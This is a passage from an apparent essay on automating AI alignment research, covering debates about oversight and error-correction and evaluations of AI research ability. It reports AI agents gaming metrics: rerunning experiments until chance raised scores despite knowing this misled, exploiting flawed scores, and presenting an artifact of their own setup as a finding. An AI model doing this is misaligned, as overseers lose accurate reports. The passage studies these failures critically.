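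Human researchers make the same kinds of mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after later experiments and Einstein's special relativity. But a company that overestimates a model's safety could release it before anyone discovers the error. Christiano was more hopeful about feedback in 2022, when he argued that researchers can test most plausible alignment methods on models that are not yet dangerous. Such tests would catch many bad methods early, but someone would still have to judge whether the results apply to the next model.

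### Leike's replies

Jacob Pfau, another coauthor, had raised similar objections in the comments on Leike's post. Pfau wrote that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that research done by one model or a few similar ones would lose that protection. Reviewers could not simply check the difficult judgments separately, because even writing code for an experiment involves dozens of small decisions about what to plot or which patterns to report.

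Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and change the models' instructions. He thought most small decisions did not matter much, but admitted that getting better judgment from models was one of the plan's biggest weak points. To bring that judgment to human level, Anthropic could collect examples from its own alignment researchers. Improving it far beyond that level would be a problem for the automated researcher to solve.

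Pfau then said a model that has seen thousands of experiments may, like a senior scientist, develop a good sense of what to try next without being able to explain it. In that case, Pfau said, people would have to either let that judgment guide the research or accept much slower progress.

Leike's replies are most convincing for the next few generations of models, while experts can still follow the work. They do less to answer Bowkis and colleagues, whose main concern is errors that careful reviewers miss. Repeating an experiment many times might not help either, because a model may make the same mistake each time.

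Bowkis and colleagues want better methods of oversight rather than an end to automation. They point out that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine related pieces of uncertain evidence, so theorists need to design rules for doing this. They also propose experiments, such as having one team get an AI to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Their argument therefore supports more theory and more experiment, but they identify what could go wrong without measuring how often it would.

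### How good are AI researchers now?

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the work of employees at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They held the models to the standards they apply to people on tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgment.

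One failure resembled what Bowkis and colleagues fear. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set such a low limit on their output that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. If other copies of Astra repeated the experiment with the same limit, they would get the same false result.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's general index of AI ability. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a problem for Leike's suggestion of having models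 try many ideas and then filtering the findings, at least if the models also do the filtering.

Epoch also tested whether AI could complete a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique that would match the gains from a recent paper neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of those gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, even though their own reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. The Claude agents in Anthropic's August study had sometimes done the same.

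None of these tasks was alignment research, and the training test covered only one invention. The tasks also demanded more of the AI than Leike's plan does at first, since an AI that cannot replace a researcher may still be very useful to one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try.

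Some evidence supports teaching models taste. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Ratings from automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A much smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27 percent better than the leading models and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers. But the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on such ratings could learn the same preference. That would be a serious drawback in a field that may need a very different kind of method.

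### Does automation favor experiments or theory?

AI agents work well on experiments that have a clear score, because they can try hundreds of variations and keep what works. But each attempt may need a training run, so progress still depends on access to chips. Agents also exploit flaws in the score, as Anthropic's did in April, so people still have to check their results.

Mathematical proofs avoid some of these problems. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. Models are also very good at mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability and scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These are small differences in test scores, but ARC's own work provides more direct evidence, since an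 internal OpenAI model has already refuted one of its conjectures.

That conjecture was precise enough for a model to work on, but much of ARC's remaining work, such as mechanistic anomaly detection, hasn't been stated as theorems that AI could try to prove. Experimenters have a similar problem with Leike's "hard fuzzy tasks".

Automation probably helps most with questions that people can make precise, whether in theory or experiment. Once a conjecture is precise, AI may settle it quickly and with little compute, which should help a small group like ARC a great deal. But a correct theorem can still rest on assumptions that training does not meet, as the work on debate showed, so someone has to test those assumptions on real models.

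There is therefore less reason to spend years on a proof that AI may soon find in a week, and more reason to work now on definitions, conjectures and tests that AI can use later. Christiano expects people in a crisis to struggle most with ambitious projects that nobody has made systematic. If he is right, a few theorists who can turn ARC's vague goals into exact questions may be more useful now than a larger number who work on the proofs.
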